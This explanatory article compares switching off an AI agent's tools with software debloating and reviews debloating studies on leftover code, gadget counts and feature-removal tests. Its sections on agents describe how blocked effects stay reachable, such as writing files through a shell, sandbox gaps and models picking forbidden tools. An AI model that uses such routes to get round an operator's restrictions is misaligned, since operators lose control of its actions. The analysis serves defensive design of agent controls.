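# Blocking versus removing tools in AI agents, and what research on software debloating predicts

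## Blocking and removing abilities in programs and in AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, for example to read a file, run a test or send a message, and uses each result in choosing its next step. Operators often want to limit what an agent can do, and they usually do so by switching off some of its tools. Debloating, an older practice in software engineering with a similar purpose, means removing or disabling code that a program's user does not need. Researchers have studied debloating for more than a decade and have repeatedly found usable remnants of the unwanted code in programs that had supposedly lost it. An agent with blocked tools may likewise keep abilities that its operator meant to take away.

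If an operator switches off a coding agent's file-writing tool but leaves its shell on, the agent can still write files, because the shell runs whatever command it receives and many ordinary commands write files. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) reports an experiment that used this kind of setup. In some runs, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had every built-in file-editing tool disallowed but kept the shell.

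The tool is gone, but the agent can still produce its effect, a changed file on the disk, through some sequence of the remaining permitted operations. The model's weights (the numbers that training sets) are also unchanged, so the model keeps whatever capabilities it had before. In everyday use, "ability" can refer to the tool, the effect or the model's capabilities, so an operator can switch off a tool and wrongly believe that the agent can no longer change the file.

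### Why programs carry code that nobody uses

A program consists largely of functions, named pieces of code that each do one job and that other code can call. Functions that many programs need, such as those for printing text or opening a network connection, sit in separate files called shared libraries. When a program starts on Linux, a loader reads the program's list of libraries and maps each one into memory before the program's own work begins (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2026, *MergeShuffle*). The program typically gets the entire library even when it needs only a few functions (Brown and Pande, 2019, *Is Less Really More?*).

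Programs on Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, used on average only about 5% of the standard C library, according to a survey cited by Zhang and Ali-Eldin. The VLC media player used the most, at 18%. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) gives the same average for more than two thousand programs on a typical Linux desktop.

Nobody has much reason to remove code. A library's developers add features to attract as many users as possible, though any one user needs only a handful. Programs grow in the same way. Brown and Pande mention cURL, a data transfer tool that handles 23 different protocols, and iTunes, which combined a media player, a shop and software for managing a hardware device. Packaging adds still more code, since developers now often ship an application in a container with everything it might depend on.

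Unused code takes up disk space and memory, but its security risk has drawn more attention. Zhang and Ali-Eldin give the example of Heartbleed, a vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL. The bug was in an optional feature that most users did not need, and every build of the library contained it.

### What debloating removes

Brown, Meily and colleagues (2023), in *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools*, divide unnecessary code into two types. Type I bloat is code that no user of the program needs. The most common example is a library function that the loader brings into memory but the program never calls. Type II bloat is code that some users need and others don't, such as an image editor's support for an obsolete file format, which is essential only for someone with an old archive.

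For Type I bloat, a debloating tool can work out on its own which functions the program might call and remove the rest. For Type II bloat, a person must first specify which features to keep, and the result is only as good as that specification. In Brown and colleagues' example of a file compressor, an aggressive user keeps only the code that compresses a file and writes the result to disk, while a conservative user removes only a few peripheral features.

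In *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026) debloated 11 programs by hand. The smallest, mkdir, which creates directories, shows how deleting some code can leave other code unused. One of its options creates nested directories and another sets permissions. For a user who needs only the permissions option, the researchers deleted the block of code that handles the nested option. No remaining code could then turn on the setting controlled by that block, so nothing called the function make_path, and they deleted it too. The debloated program kept 2,967 of the original 5,673 lines.

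The result was different for sed, a program that edits text according to commands, because they kept the option that runs user-written scripts. A script can use any of sed's features, so keeping that one option meant keeping 92% of the code.

Debloating tools also differ in how they handle unwanted code. Some delete it from the source before the program is built. Zhang and Ali-Eldin's tool, MergeShuffle, works on libraries that are already built. It overwrites the unwanted parts with an instruction that interrupts execution, then packs the rest into a smaller file. Other tools leave the file on disk untouched and blank out functions only in the memory of the running program. All of these tools act on the code itself, so hiding a command from a menu would not count as debloating.

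### Why leftover code matters to an attacker

Heartbleed was a flaw in code that most people did not need. Code without flaws can also help an attacker, but only one who has already gained some access.

Attackers could once make a program misbehave by sending it machine instructions disguised as data and causing it to run them. Modern operating systems block this by treating each region of memory as either writable or executable, never both, so instructions that arrive as data do not run. Attackers responded by reusing instructions already in the program. Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues (2012) showed in *Return-Oriented Programming* that an attacker can produce arbitrary behaviour by chaining together short sequences of these existing instructions.

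Such a sequence is usually called a gadget. Brown and Pande define it as a few machine instructions ending in a return, an indirect jump or an indirect call. This last instruction sends execution somewhere else, which allows one gadget to lead to the next. Gadgets are by-products of ordinary code, and a library that a program barely uses supplies them as readily as one it uses constantly.

To use gadgets in a code-reuse attack, an attacker first needs a separate bug that gives control over what the program executes next, such as one that lets overlong input overwrite the memory that records where the program should resume. Brown and Pande argue that once an attacker has such a bug, the total number of gadgets matters little, because the attacker needs only the particular ones that a given attack requires.

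### How an agent acts

A language model by itself produces text, so it can describe deleting a file but cannot delete one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a model depends on software and permissions to perform the actions it describes. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that offers it tools, runs its calls and returns the results.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The list gives each tool's name, a short description and the parameters that a call must supply. The model then generates either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces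 a message for the user, sometimes after hundreds of tool calls.

Bolin's sample list consists of a shell, a tool for updating a plan, a web search and a weather forecast. The forecast tool only returns forecasts, whereas the shell is a general-purpose tool that can do the work of many narrower ones, much like the script option in sed. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) contrasts giving an agent a shell, which permits arbitrary code execution and so needs controls on what it can execute and reach, with giving it a curated catalogue, which exposes only the functions that the deployer has authorised.

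### Where a restriction can sit

An operator can restrict an agent by shortening the list of tools the model sees, checking tool calls when the model makes them, limiting the environment where the calls run, or changing the model's weights.

The simplest method is to remove a tool from the list given to the model. In Claude Code, a rule that denies a tool by its bare name removes it from the model's context, according to Anthropic's documentation. This can eliminate an effect if no other tool produces it. *AuthorityLens* (2026) describes such a case in Google's Gemini agent. In planning mode, the shell, a general-purpose tool, was absent from the list. The agent could still read files through other tools, but it could not delete them in the audited configuration. This differs from the opening case, where the general-purpose tool remains available.

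Telling a model in its prompt not to use a tool is weaker than removing the tool from its list, because the model can still call it. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) reports that, on tasks where the most relevant tool was forbidden, models chose forbidden tools in up to 37% of cases even when given an explicit list of permitted ones. Those tasks were adversarial by design, and models may choose forbidden tools less often in ordinary work. The experiment with restricted coding agents had to rely on a prompt to keep Codex from using its patching tool, and the measured leakage stayed below 1%.

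A check at the call leaves the tool on the list and inspects each use. For example, a rule may let an agent run shell commands but refuse those that delete files. The harness compares the rule with the text of the command, but a command can refer to the same program in more than one way, so Anthropic warns that a rule of this kind "isn't a security boundary around the program". Anthropic's file path rules cover more. A rule against editing a given file covers the built-in file tools, shell file commands that the harness recognises, and output that a command redirects into the file, but not a script that opens the file directly. Such a rule would therefore close only part of the gap for the agent in the opening case.

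In interface-level gating, an operator blocks a tool by name, either in the tool list or at the call, but leaves in place the means to produce its effect. In environment enforcement, the operating system, the network or a missing credential sets a limit that holds whichever tool the agent uses. For example, an agent whose only access to a database is a read-only login cannot alter its records. Course slides from UT Austin describe such limits as ones that "hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing".

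Sandboxes also limit abilities, by confining running programs to certain files and network addresses. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that they restrict an agent's actions even where the policy layer has authorised those actions. However, a sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. According to Anthropic, the operating system applies Claude Code's sandbox to shell commands and any processes they start, which by default can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. The agent's own file tools run outside the sandbox, under the permission rules, and so do local servers that supply additional tools. The sandbox is off by default, and unless the operator forbids it, a command that fails inside may run again outside, subject to the session's approval settings. Bolin reports a similar boundary for Codex, where the sandbox covers the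 shell tool that Codex provides and other tools must supply their own safeguards.

Developers can also restrict an agent through its model's weights. Most chatbot users have seen this when a model declines a request because its developer trained it to. *AgentTrust* (2026) contrasts training safety into the agent itself with external checks, which need no retraining and can catch mistakes that a trained model still makes. A model that declines a request may still be able to comply, so some researchers try to remove the ability, either through further training meant to delete it (unlearning) or by keeping the relevant material out of the training data.

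### What a working restriction requires

For everything outside the weights, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give a condition that a sound restriction must meet. Let P be the policy that someone has approved and M(P) the rules and credentials that implement it. Let E(M(P)) be all the effects that those controls allow, and let α translate these effects into the terms of the policy. The restriction holds if

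α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

where ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits. In words, every effect that the controls let through must be one that the policy allows. Suppose the policy in the opening case is that the agent may not write files. The control is a shorter tool list. Among the effects it lets through is a file written by way of the shell, which the policy forbids, so the condition fails, even though the harness has applied its rule without error.

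The condition concerns effects rather than names, and an example from Zhou and Zhang shows why this is necessary. A user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. If the system turns this permission into a general credential for sending mail, the mail service can check the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob. A tool's effects can also change while its name and parameters stay the same. For example, a tool that begins to forward data to an outside service creates a new disclosure.

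In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) found that five of ten kinds of effect in one coding agent's tool inventory were still reachable through the shell after every other tool that produced them was removed.

Three claims need separate evidence. The first is that removing code from programs leaves usable remains, which researchers can check by examining the debloated program. The second is that blocking an agent's tools may also leave the effects of those tools reachable. This does not follow from the evidence about programs, because a blocked tool is usually still intact, whereas a debloater at least tries to destroy the code. The third concerns model weights, which may or may not behave like code. A function has a beginning and an end in a file, so a debloater can delete exactly that code. A learned ability has no such markings, so a model that stops showing an ability after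 further training may have lost it or may only have stopped using it.

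## Measurements of the code left in debloated programs

Developers of debloating tools have often supported their security claims by counting gadgets, the short instruction sequences that an attacker can chain together. They reason that fewer gadgets give an attacker less to work with. Brown and Pande tested this reasoning on 21 debloated variants of 13 software packages. Every variant had fewer gadgets than its original, but between 33% and 72% of the functional gadgets in the variants (those that do an attacker's computing, such as adding two numbers) were not in the original package.

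Brown and Pande made nine of the variants with CHISEL, a tool that deletes pieces of source code by trial and error and keeps a deletion only if the program still passes a test script. These nine were small command-line programs, such as gzip and tar, cut down to a few core functions. They made the other 12 with their own tool, CARVE, by debloating four packages at three levels each, from conservative to aggressive. A developer marks the lines of source code that belong to each feature, and CARVE deletes the lines for unwanted features.

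Conservative debloating of libcurl, the library behind the cURL transfer tool, reduced the total number of gadgets by 214, or 2%, but 4,727 of the gadgets in the new version had not been in the old one. Nearly 5,000 old gadgets must therefore have disappeared, which the net count does not show.

In the table in Brown and Pande's paper, new gadgets were the majority in 10 of the 21 variants, and their lowest share was 33%. The paper's text instead gives 12 variants and a minimum of 35%. The USENIX version has the same table and the same mismatch. *Not So Fast* (Brown, Pruett and colleagues, 2020) agrees with the table. It reports an average share of new gadgets of 39.5% after conservative debloating, which is exactly the mean of the table's four conservative rows.

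### How deleting code creates gadgets

Most of these tools shorten the source code rather than cutting a piece out of the finished program. The compiler then translates the remaining code into machine instructions from scratch. Because the source code has changed, the compiler may choose different instructions or put them in a different order.

Brown and Pande trace this in curl_version, a function in libcurl. CARVE removed eight lines of its source code. The original function ended with three blocks of instructions connected by jumps. Without the eight lines, the jumps were unnecessary, so the compiler merged the three blocks into one and could reorder instructions throughout it. One of the original gadgets disappeared, two others survived unchanged and two new ones appeared, so the shorter function had one more gadget than the original.

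Deletions can trigger many other compiler operations. If a deletion leaves a variable with only one possible value, the compiler may replace the variable with a constant. If it shortens a list, the compiler may translate the loop over that list differently. The compiler may also copy a small function into the place that calls it. Each of these operations changes the instructions near a return or an indirect jump, where gadgets form.

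Gadgets also arise from instructions that the compiler produces by accident. On x86 processors, which most PCs and servers use, instructions vary in length and the processor can start reading at any byte, so an attacker can direct it to the middle of an instruction, where the same bytes have another meaning. *Not So Fast* gives the example of an instruction that adds 91 to a stored value. On its own, the byte that holds the number 91 is an instruction that loads a value from the stack (the memory where the program keeps track of function calls). Any change to the intended instructions therefore also changes the accidental ones, in ways that are hard to predict.

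Compiler optimisation, like debloating, can introduce new gadgets. For *Not So Fast*, Brown and colleagues built 1,187 variants of 20 programs using two common compilers and different optimisation settings. The optimised versions consistently contained gadgets that were more useful to an attacker than those in the unoptimised versions. The researchers also wrote recompilation steps that target the gadgets. These steps reduced the number of useful gadgets by an average of 31.8%, with almost no effect on speed and without removing any features.

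Some debloating tools may even increase the total number of gadgets. Bilal and colleagues point out that tools based on static analysis, which examine a program without running it, can create several specialised copies of one function, and that these copies may add gadgets.

### What the remaining gadgets can do

An attacker needs particular gadgets, so Brown and Pande proposed four measures of how useful the gadgets left after debloating are. They wrote a program, the Gadget Set Analyzer, to calculate these measures.

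Expressivity is the number of kinds of basic operation that a program's gadgets can perform. The analyser checks for 11 classes of operation that a practical return-oriented exploit needs, or 35 if the exploit must also work when the operating system randomises where code sits in memory. It checks for another set of 17 to test whether the gadgets could carry out any computation. One gadget is enough to satisfy a class, so a program can lose most of its gadgets without losing expressivity, provided that one of each kind remains.

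On the 11 gadget classes for a practical exploit, expressivity fell in five of the 21 variants, stayed the same in 13 and rose in three. All five reductions were in the small programs debloated with CHISEL. Aggressive debloating removed 40% of libcurl's gadgets, but the remaining gadgets covered ten classes, up from nine.

*Analyzing the Gadgets* (Follner, Bartel and Bodden, 2016) introduced gadget quality, a measure of how easily an attacker can use a gadget. A clean gadget does only one job. Others also overwrite a value that the attacker needs, or work only if some other value happens to be a valid memory address. The score starts at zero and rises with each such complication, so a higher score means the gadget is harder to use. Follner and colleagues developed the measure because researchers were reporting gadget reductions of over 99% without examining the gadgets that remained. They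 argue that a 90% reduction leaving 50 awkward gadgets is probably safer than a 99.5% reduction leaving exactly the seven that an attack requires.

They tried their measures on MPX, an Intel processor extension meant to prevent buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. They compiled eight programs with and without MPX. The protected versions contained on average 17% more useful gadgets, because the protection adds code.

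Brown and Pande extended the scoring to more types of gadget and found that, on balance, the remaining gadgets became easier to use in 11 of their 21 variants and harder in only two. These results are weaker than they look because Brown and Pande counted changes as small as 0.1 in the average score, although the smallest penalty in the scheme is 0.5. In their later comparison of debloating tools, Brown and colleagues treated changes below 0.5 as insignificant, and only one of the 11 variants meets that threshold.

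The third measure is the number of special-purpose gadgets, which do jobs that ordinary computation cannot, such as making a system call (a request to the operating system) or keeping a chain of gadgets running in order. They are rare, and some attacks are impossible without them. Debloating eliminated at least one type in eight variants, did not reduce the number in another eight and increased it in four. The best results again came from CHISEL's small programs, six of which lost all their system-call gadgets.

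Gadget locality is the percentage of the remaining gadgets that are unchanged and at the same address as in the original program. It was zero in 19 of the 21 variants. In the other two, only three and five gadgets stayed in place, respectively.

### One program, two tools

Brown and Pande also used both tools on chown, a program that changes a file's owner. They set CARVE to remove the features that CHISEL's developers had specified, which were options for handling links and controlling what the program prints.

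| Measure | Original | CHISEL | CARVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gadgets | 502 | 175 | 373 |
| Classes for a practical exploit (of 11) | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Classes for an exploit that withstands address randomisation (of 35) | 9 | 5 | 13 |
| Classes for arbitrary computation (of 17) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Usable gadgets ending in a return | 223 | 99 | 132 |
| Average score of those gadgets (higher is harder to use) | 1.33 | 1.34 | 0.92 |
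| System-call gadgets | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gadget locality | n/a | 0% | 0% |

CHISEL reduced the number of gadgets in chown by 65% but did not reduce their expressivity, measured as the number of gadget classes available for a practical exploit. CARVE reduced the number of gadgets by 26% and increased their expressivity. Among gadgets that end in a jump or a call instead of a return, CARVE left fewer usable ones than CHISEL did, and they were much harder to use than those in the original program.

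The original chown satisfied only three of the 11 classes, so by this measure its own code was insufficient for a practical exploit both before and after debloating. The same holds for all 13 packages and all 21 variants, none of which reached 11. They may still be exploitable, because the analyser examined only the program's own file, and an attacker can also use gadgets in the shared libraries that a running program loads. The analyser also classified only short gadgets that end in a return, and longer ones might fill some of the missing classes. The increase from three classes to five therefore means that debloating added to an attacker's options, but not that chown went from secure to insecure.

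Removing less code can sometimes give a better result. After conservative debloating, libcurl had higher expressivity on two of the three scales and one more system-call gadget than the original. Brown and Pande compared the features removed in the different variants and guessed that removing two groups of network protocols had caused this. When they debloated the library again with both groups kept, one expressivity measure improved on the original, another was unchanged, and the number of system-call gadgets fell. The new version gained one special-purpose gadget, but it duplicated the function of one already there. The analyser could not identify which functions the unwanted gadgets came from, so the researchers found this solution partly by trial and error.

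### Results across ten tools

The 2019 study covered two tools and mostly small programs. Brown and colleagues later applied the same four measures to ten tools and 20 programs, including complex ones such as the web server nginx and the image editor ImageMagick. One tool failed to produce any debloated variants, and the other nine produced 136.

The researchers averaged the results for each tool at three levels of program complexity. They counted a change as significant if it was at least two expressivity classes or half a point of gadget quality. No tool achieved a significant average improvement on either measure. The only significant change was for the worse, an average increase of 3.5 expressivity classes when TRIMMER debloated the four most complex programs. TRIMMER treats a user's chosen settings as fixed and has the compiler remove whatever those settings make unnecessary.

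TRIMMER and another tool, OCCAM, also caused some debloated programs to load libraries that the originals had not needed. The gadget scores for these two tools cover only the program file, so they leave out any gadgets in the extra libraries.

Some of the averages are close to zero because CHISEL left five of the more complex programs unmodified, including both high-complexity programs it had supposedly debloated. The average change of zero for those two programs is therefore not evidence of what CHISEL does when it removes code.

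Results for special-purpose gadgets were mixed. CHISEL eliminated all system-call gadgets from three programs and introduced them into one that had none. CHISEL-GT, a commercial version, eliminated them from one program and introduced them into three. Two tools substantially reduced the types of special-purpose gadget available. Both discard unneeded library code and build the rest into the program, so they act on the libraries that Brown and Pande's analysis left out.

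Locality, the share of gadgets left unchanged at their old addresses, was the only security measure that improved consistently. It was zero in 109 of the 136 variants, below 0.5% in another 18, and between 4% and 82% in the remaining nine.

### What debloating does achieve

Low locality helps defend against code-reuse exploits, which typically contain the address of each gadget in their chain. If the gadgets have moved, the exploit fails, and the attacker has to obtain a copy of the debloated program, search it for gadgets and build a new chain. Attackers usually rely on thousands of machines running identical software. If users debloat a program in different ways, an exploit for one version will probably not work on another.

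This protection comes from rearranging the code, which an operating system or compiler can do without removing any of it. It also does little against an attacker who has a copy of the exact variant in use. Brown and colleagues mention that some complex attacks do not depend on fixed addresses.

Debloating can also strengthen other defences. *Large-scale Debloating of Binary Shared Libraries* (Agadakos, DeMarinis and colleagues, 2020) presents Nibbler, a tool that works on compiled libraries without their source code. Nibbler determines which functions a given set of programs could ever call and overwrites the rest with an instruction that halts the program. In the paper's tests, it erased 59% to 82% of the libraries' functions.

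"Nibbler: Debloating Binary Shared Libraries" measured how debloating affects control-flow integrity, a defence that restricts where a program's execution can jump. Lower-overhead versions of this defence leave an attacker many permitted targets, because they let a function return to any point directly after a call and let an indirect call reach any function that the program might plausibly call that way. Under these rules, Nibbler reduced the number of gadgets reachable through returns by an average of 75%, and the number reachable through indirect calls by 49%. Without the defence, the reductions were smaller. In the standard C library used by the web server Nginx, Nibbler removed 49% of all gadgets, compared with 74% of those that an attacker could still reach under the defence.

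Nibbler also reduced the slowdown from a second defence, Shuffler, which continuously moves a program's code around in memory so that any addresses an attacker discovers soon become useless. This constant copying slows the program down. Nginx handled about 51% of its normal traffic with Shuffler alone, and about 61% when Nibbler had removed unused code first.

Agadakos and colleagues also tested three existing exploits against real software. All three failed once Nibbler had processed the libraries, because it had erased gadgets or whole functions that the exploits used. They add that an attacker could easily modify the exploits to use the remaining code. They also doubt that removing library code eliminates vulnerabilities, because Nibbler removes only code that a program can never reach, and nobody could trigger a bug there in normal operation. The exception is an attacker who has already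 taken control of the program and uses a bug in unused code to gain further access.

Nibbler's results are compatible with those of Brown and colleagues. Most of the tools in the larger comparison removed features from a program and rebuilt it, but left the shared libraries unchanged. Nibbler works on the libraries, and its largest gains depend on a second defence that already blocks most of an attacker's routes.

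### When a measure improves and security does not

A defence can work as designed and still make little difference to an attacker. *Is Cleaning Costly?* (Callahan and Shaikh, 2026) reports an example in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its focus on security. The example concerns memory addresses, not debloating, but the paper explicitly connects it to gadget counts.

When a program calls a function, it stores the address it should return to. The address often stays in memory after the function has finished. An attacker who can read it learns where a library is, and therefore where its gadgets are. Since 2024, OpenBSD has used a compiler option that erases each return address as soon as the program no longer needs it.

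Callahan and Shaikh adapted this option to FreeBSD, a related system. Their test program called library functions many times and then searched its own memory for addresses in the C library. The option reduced the number of leftover return addresses from 20 to two, but it did not affect 90 other addresses in memory that pointed into the library. The total fell only from 110 to 92, and an attacker often needs just one address. The protected code was about 8% larger. Realistic workloads ran up to 2% slower, and the worst case in a set of artificial tests was 27% slower.

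Callahan and Shaikh call this a local success that may not be a global one. They compare it to what management researchers call surrogation, in which people start to treat a measure as the goal it was supposed to represent. Counting erased addresses is much easier than determining whether a defence hinders attackers. They see the same substitution in gadget counts, and cite earlier work in which programs that had lost 90% to 99% of their gadgets still had enough variety for an attack. Counting the tools an agent has left after an operator blocks some of them would invite the same mistake.

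Callahan and Shaikh's evidence comes from one artificial program, and they did not attempt an attack. OpenBSD's developers said from the start that the option would not remove other kinds of address. OpenBSD also rearranges its C library at random each time the computer starts, which might make a leaked address less useful, but Callahan and Shaikh did not test the two protections together.

Gadget counts remain in use despite these criticisms. *Large Language Models-Aided Program Debloating* (2025) measures a program's attack surface by its number of gadgets, but also uses a separate tool to compare the number of vulnerabilities debloating removes with the number it introduces. Bilal and colleagues describe the gadget count as an imperfect proxy that can create "a false sense of accomplishment".

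### From gadgets to attacks

The better measures are also proxies for how easily a program can be attacked. Brown and Pande did not try to attack any of their 21 variants, nor did Brown and colleagues try to attack any of their 136. A program can have gadgets for all 11 classes but no bug that would let an attacker use them. Even with a bug that gives control over the program, an attacker must locate the gadgets, get past any other defences and assemble a chain in which no gadget disrupts the next.

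Follner and colleagues report that, in their experience, tools that automatically build gadget chains often fail even when the necessary gadgets are available. This may be due more to the tools' limits than to any real obstacle, since a skilled person might succeed where they fail.

The measures can also miss improvements. Deleting an undiscovered bug that an attacker could have reached makes a program safer, but may not change its gadget scores. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tools may have removed such bugs and that they had no general way to check. They chose not to count known vulnerabilities that debloating removed, because whether a bug disappears depends mainly on whether it happens to be in code the user doesn't need. Installing the developer's fix for a known bug is usually easier and less risky than debloating.

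Gadget scores also do not reveal whether an unwanted feature still works, which researchers have to test by running the program.

A more direct approach is to attempt the attacks. Follner and colleagues describe earlier research in which a person tried three kinds of attack on a small vulnerable program protected by various forms of control-flow integrity. Manual testing like this shows whether an attack is possible in practice, but the outcome depends on the attacker's skill, and the method is too slow for large numbers of programs.

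## Tests of whether removed features are gone

A file compressor may still compress files after someone has debloated it to leave only decompression. The direct test is to run it with the compression option and check the result. Brown and colleagues built a tool called DIFFER to run such tests systematically for their comparison of ten debloating tools.

DIFFER is a differential tester that runs the original program and a debloated variant on the same input and compares what they do. The user supplies sample inputs for features that should remain and for features that should be gone. The two programs' outputs should match for the first group and differ for the second, because the debloated program should no longer be able to perform the removed features. DIFFER reports any unexpected match, difference or crash, and a person inspects the report. Some differences are harmless, such as a timestamp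 in the output, so users can write rules to ignore them. DIFFER also generates variations on the sample inputs, since a feature may fail on one input and work on another.

The researchers ran DIFFER for up to 12 hours on each of 90 debloated variants that had passed a simpler test of the features they were supposed to keep. More than a third of the debloated programs had failed that simpler test. After discarding false alarms, the researchers found errors or crashes in 25 of the 90 variants (28%). Of the other 65, 39 (60%) still contained features marked for removal, and 26 passed. Some of the 25 faulty variants may also have kept unwanted features, so 39 may be an undercount.

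Twenty of the 26 successes came from two tools, Libfilter and the static version of Binary Reduce, which remove only library functions that the program never calls. Neither tool takes a list of unwanted features, so their variants presumably passed only because they still worked. The other six variants had lost the features chosen for removal and still ran correctly. Brown and colleagues count these as six successes in 180 attempts, although eight tools and 20 programs would make only 160. The success rate is below 4% either way. Five of the six were simple command-line programs, so the study has almost no examples of a tool cleanly removing a feature from larger software.

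A program can also run without errors because the tool removed nothing. The dynamic version of Binary Reduce, which tries to remove features, produced one variant that reached testing with DIFFER. That variant worked, but it still had features marked for removal, and its file was larger than the original.

An unexpected match is good evidence that a feature still works, but finding none is weaker evidence that the feature is gone, because DIFFER cannot try every input to a complex program.

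### Comparison with programs trimmed by hand

Running a program does not show how much unneeded code is left in it, so Bilal and colleagues measured this against 11 programs they had debloated by hand. Two researchers trimmed each program independently. Their agreement averaged about 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The lowest score was 0.84, for chown. They disagreed mainly over leftovers, such as an unused data structure that one of them had overlooked.

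The researchers then ran debloating tools on the original programs and counted two kinds of error. False removal is needed code that the tool deleted, as a share of all the code in the hand-trimmed version. False retention is unneeded code that the tool kept, as a share of all the code that the researchers had removed by hand. Let U be the set of lines or functions in the original program, G the set in the hand-trimmed version and D the set in the tool's output. Then

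false removal = |G − D| / |G|

false retention = |D − G| / |U − G|

A tool that changed nothing would score 0% on false removal and 100% on false retention, while one that deleted the whole program would score the reverse.

The table gives averages for seven tools, leaving out programs on which a tool timed out or produced code that would not compile. The researchers inspected the output of an eighth tool, RAZOR, but did not score it because RAZOR works on compiled programs, which are hard to match with source code.

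| Tool | How it chooses what to keep | Unit counted | False removal | False retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLADE | Test cases | Lines | 71% | 9% |
| CHISEL | Test cases | Lines | 73% | 10% |
| COV | Test cases | Lines | 55% | 24% |
| COV_A | Test cases and static analysis | Lines | 29% | 57% |
| LMCAS | Static analysis | Functions | 5% | 85% |
| TRIMMER | Static analysis | Functions | 6% | 66% |
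| OCCAM | Static analysis | Functions | 0% | 80% |

Debloating tools driven by test cases keep the code that the tests run and delete much of the rest. The worst result was for sed, where BLADE deleted 94% of the needed lines. The researchers had kept sed's script option, which needs nearly all of the program's code, and an ordinary set of tests is unlikely to run that much. *RAZOR* (Qian, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes the extreme case, in which a program only has to handle a fixed set of inputs and debloating amounts to storing a table of inputs and outputs.

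Static tools keep anything the program might need. They rarely deleted needed functions, but on average they kept between 66% and 85% of the unneeded ones. In five programs, LMCAS kept every unneeded function. These figures are not directly comparable with those for lines, since a function counts as kept even if the tool has cut some of the code inside it. A high percentage also does not prove that an unwanted feature still runs, because it measures only leftover code.

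Ten of the 11 programs are command-line utilities. The other is the web server nginx, and only BLADE and OCCAM produced a version of it that the researchers could score.

Klauke, Ponta and colleagues (2025), in *A Soundness and Precision Benchmark for Java Debloating Tools*, found a similar trade-off in Java. They wrote 59 small test cases covering 13 features of the language and specified by hand which code each one needed. All three tools they tested deleted some needed code. Deptrim, the most cautious, did so for only one of the 13 features, but in one group of tests it removed just seven of 20 unneeded methods (Java's term for functions), while another tool, ProGuard, removed 19.

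ProGuard deleted needed code for seven language features. Three of the resulting programs crashed, and the other four ran but behaved differently. A program can keep running with the wrong behaviour when a tool deletes a method written to replace a more general one, because Java then calls the general method instead. The test cases are artificial, so they show which language features cause trouble but not how often real programs would break.

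### Features that survive in part

A partly removed feature can be more dangerous than an intact one. Bilal and colleagues used the debloating tool COV_A to reduce the file compressor gzip to decompression only. COV_A left some of the compression code in place, including the step that deletes the original file after gzip compresses it. If a user ran this version with a compression option, it could delete the original without producing a compressed copy.

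Debloating can also damage features the user wants to keep. CHISEL debloated rm, which deletes files, for a user who needs to delete whole directories. It removed checks that stop rm if its record of the directory tree is missing or an earlier step has failed. Without these checks, rm can keep deleting files when that record is invalid.

BLADE removed a different check from rm, the one that makes rm skip the entries for the current directory and its parent. Like CHISEL, BLADE tests each deletion by running the shortened program. The shortened rm deleted the /bin directory, which holds basic system programs, from the container running the experiment, and the debloating process crashed.

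Safety checks like these have no visible effect when everything goes well, so a program may pass its tests without them. The same is true of error handling. For example, mkdir prints a message when the operating system fails to create a directory. To reach that code, a test would have to make the operating system fail, perhaps by using up the disk's capacity for new files. Bilal and colleagues argue that adding more tests of the usual kind would not solve this, because such tests vary the user's input but not the system around the program.

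Some tools' own checks were also faulty. Qian and colleagues ran CHISEL's debloated versions of ten programs on test cases from CHISEL's developers, and seven of the ten failed at least one. The debloated bzip2, for instance, decompressed its input whatever option the user chose. Qian and colleagues found that CHISEL's checking script counted a timeout as a pass and discarded the program's output, so it could not detect endless loops or missing results.

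Qian and colleagues also looked for known vulnerabilities in these programs. CHISEL removed six but brought back three old ones by deleting the code that had fixed them. RAZOR, their own tool, removed four and brought back none. These counts cover only known vulnerabilities, and none of these studies tested whether attackers succeeded less often against debloated programs in everyday use.

A safer approach is to replace the deleted code, for example with an error message and a clean exit. Brown and colleagues found that only one of the tools they surveyed, CARVE, supports this, and developers have to write the replacement code themselves.

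### Disabling code without deleting it

CHISEL and BLADE delete source code before the program is built. Tools that work on finished programs usually disable the code where it is, because moving it can break references to it.

Libfilter overwrites unneeded library functions with halt instructions. Only the operating system may execute a halt instruction, so an ordinary program that reaches one triggers an error. Agadakos and colleagues chose a different instruction for Nibbler, which produces a more distinctive error signal. Both tools erase the function's instructions without shrinking the file.

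RAZOR leaves the original instructions in the file because programs sometimes read data stored among those instructions. It copies the code that the program needs into a new section and marks the old section as non-executable. As a result, its debloated files are larger than the originals, by an average of 17% for the simplest programs in the comparison by Brown and colleagues. If the program tries to run code that RAZOR left out of the new section, a fault handler stops it and records the chain of function calls that led there.

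A program debloated with RAZOR may still contain every byte of an unwanted feature, but it cannot run the feature because the operating system and processor enforce memory permissions that prevent it. Leftover bytes therefore do not prove that a program can still run a feature. Sandboxes and missing credentials can limit an AI agent in a similar way.

This protection works only while the permissions stay the same. Programs can ask the operating system to change them, and Brown and colleagues mention that attackers make this request through reused code. An attacker who had already taken control of a program might therefore be able to make the old section executable again, but this would not restore code that had been overwritten.

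Disabling code reliably is also of little use if the tool disables the wrong code. In the same comparison, 15 of RAZOR's variants passed the initial test of the features they were supposed to keep, but none passed DIFFER.

RAZOR records which instructions run during the user's test cases and keeps those. It then uses one of four rules to add code that the tests missed but that seems related. The strictest rule only allows new jumps between pieces of code that have already run, while the loosest adds paths that call library functions similar to those already in use.

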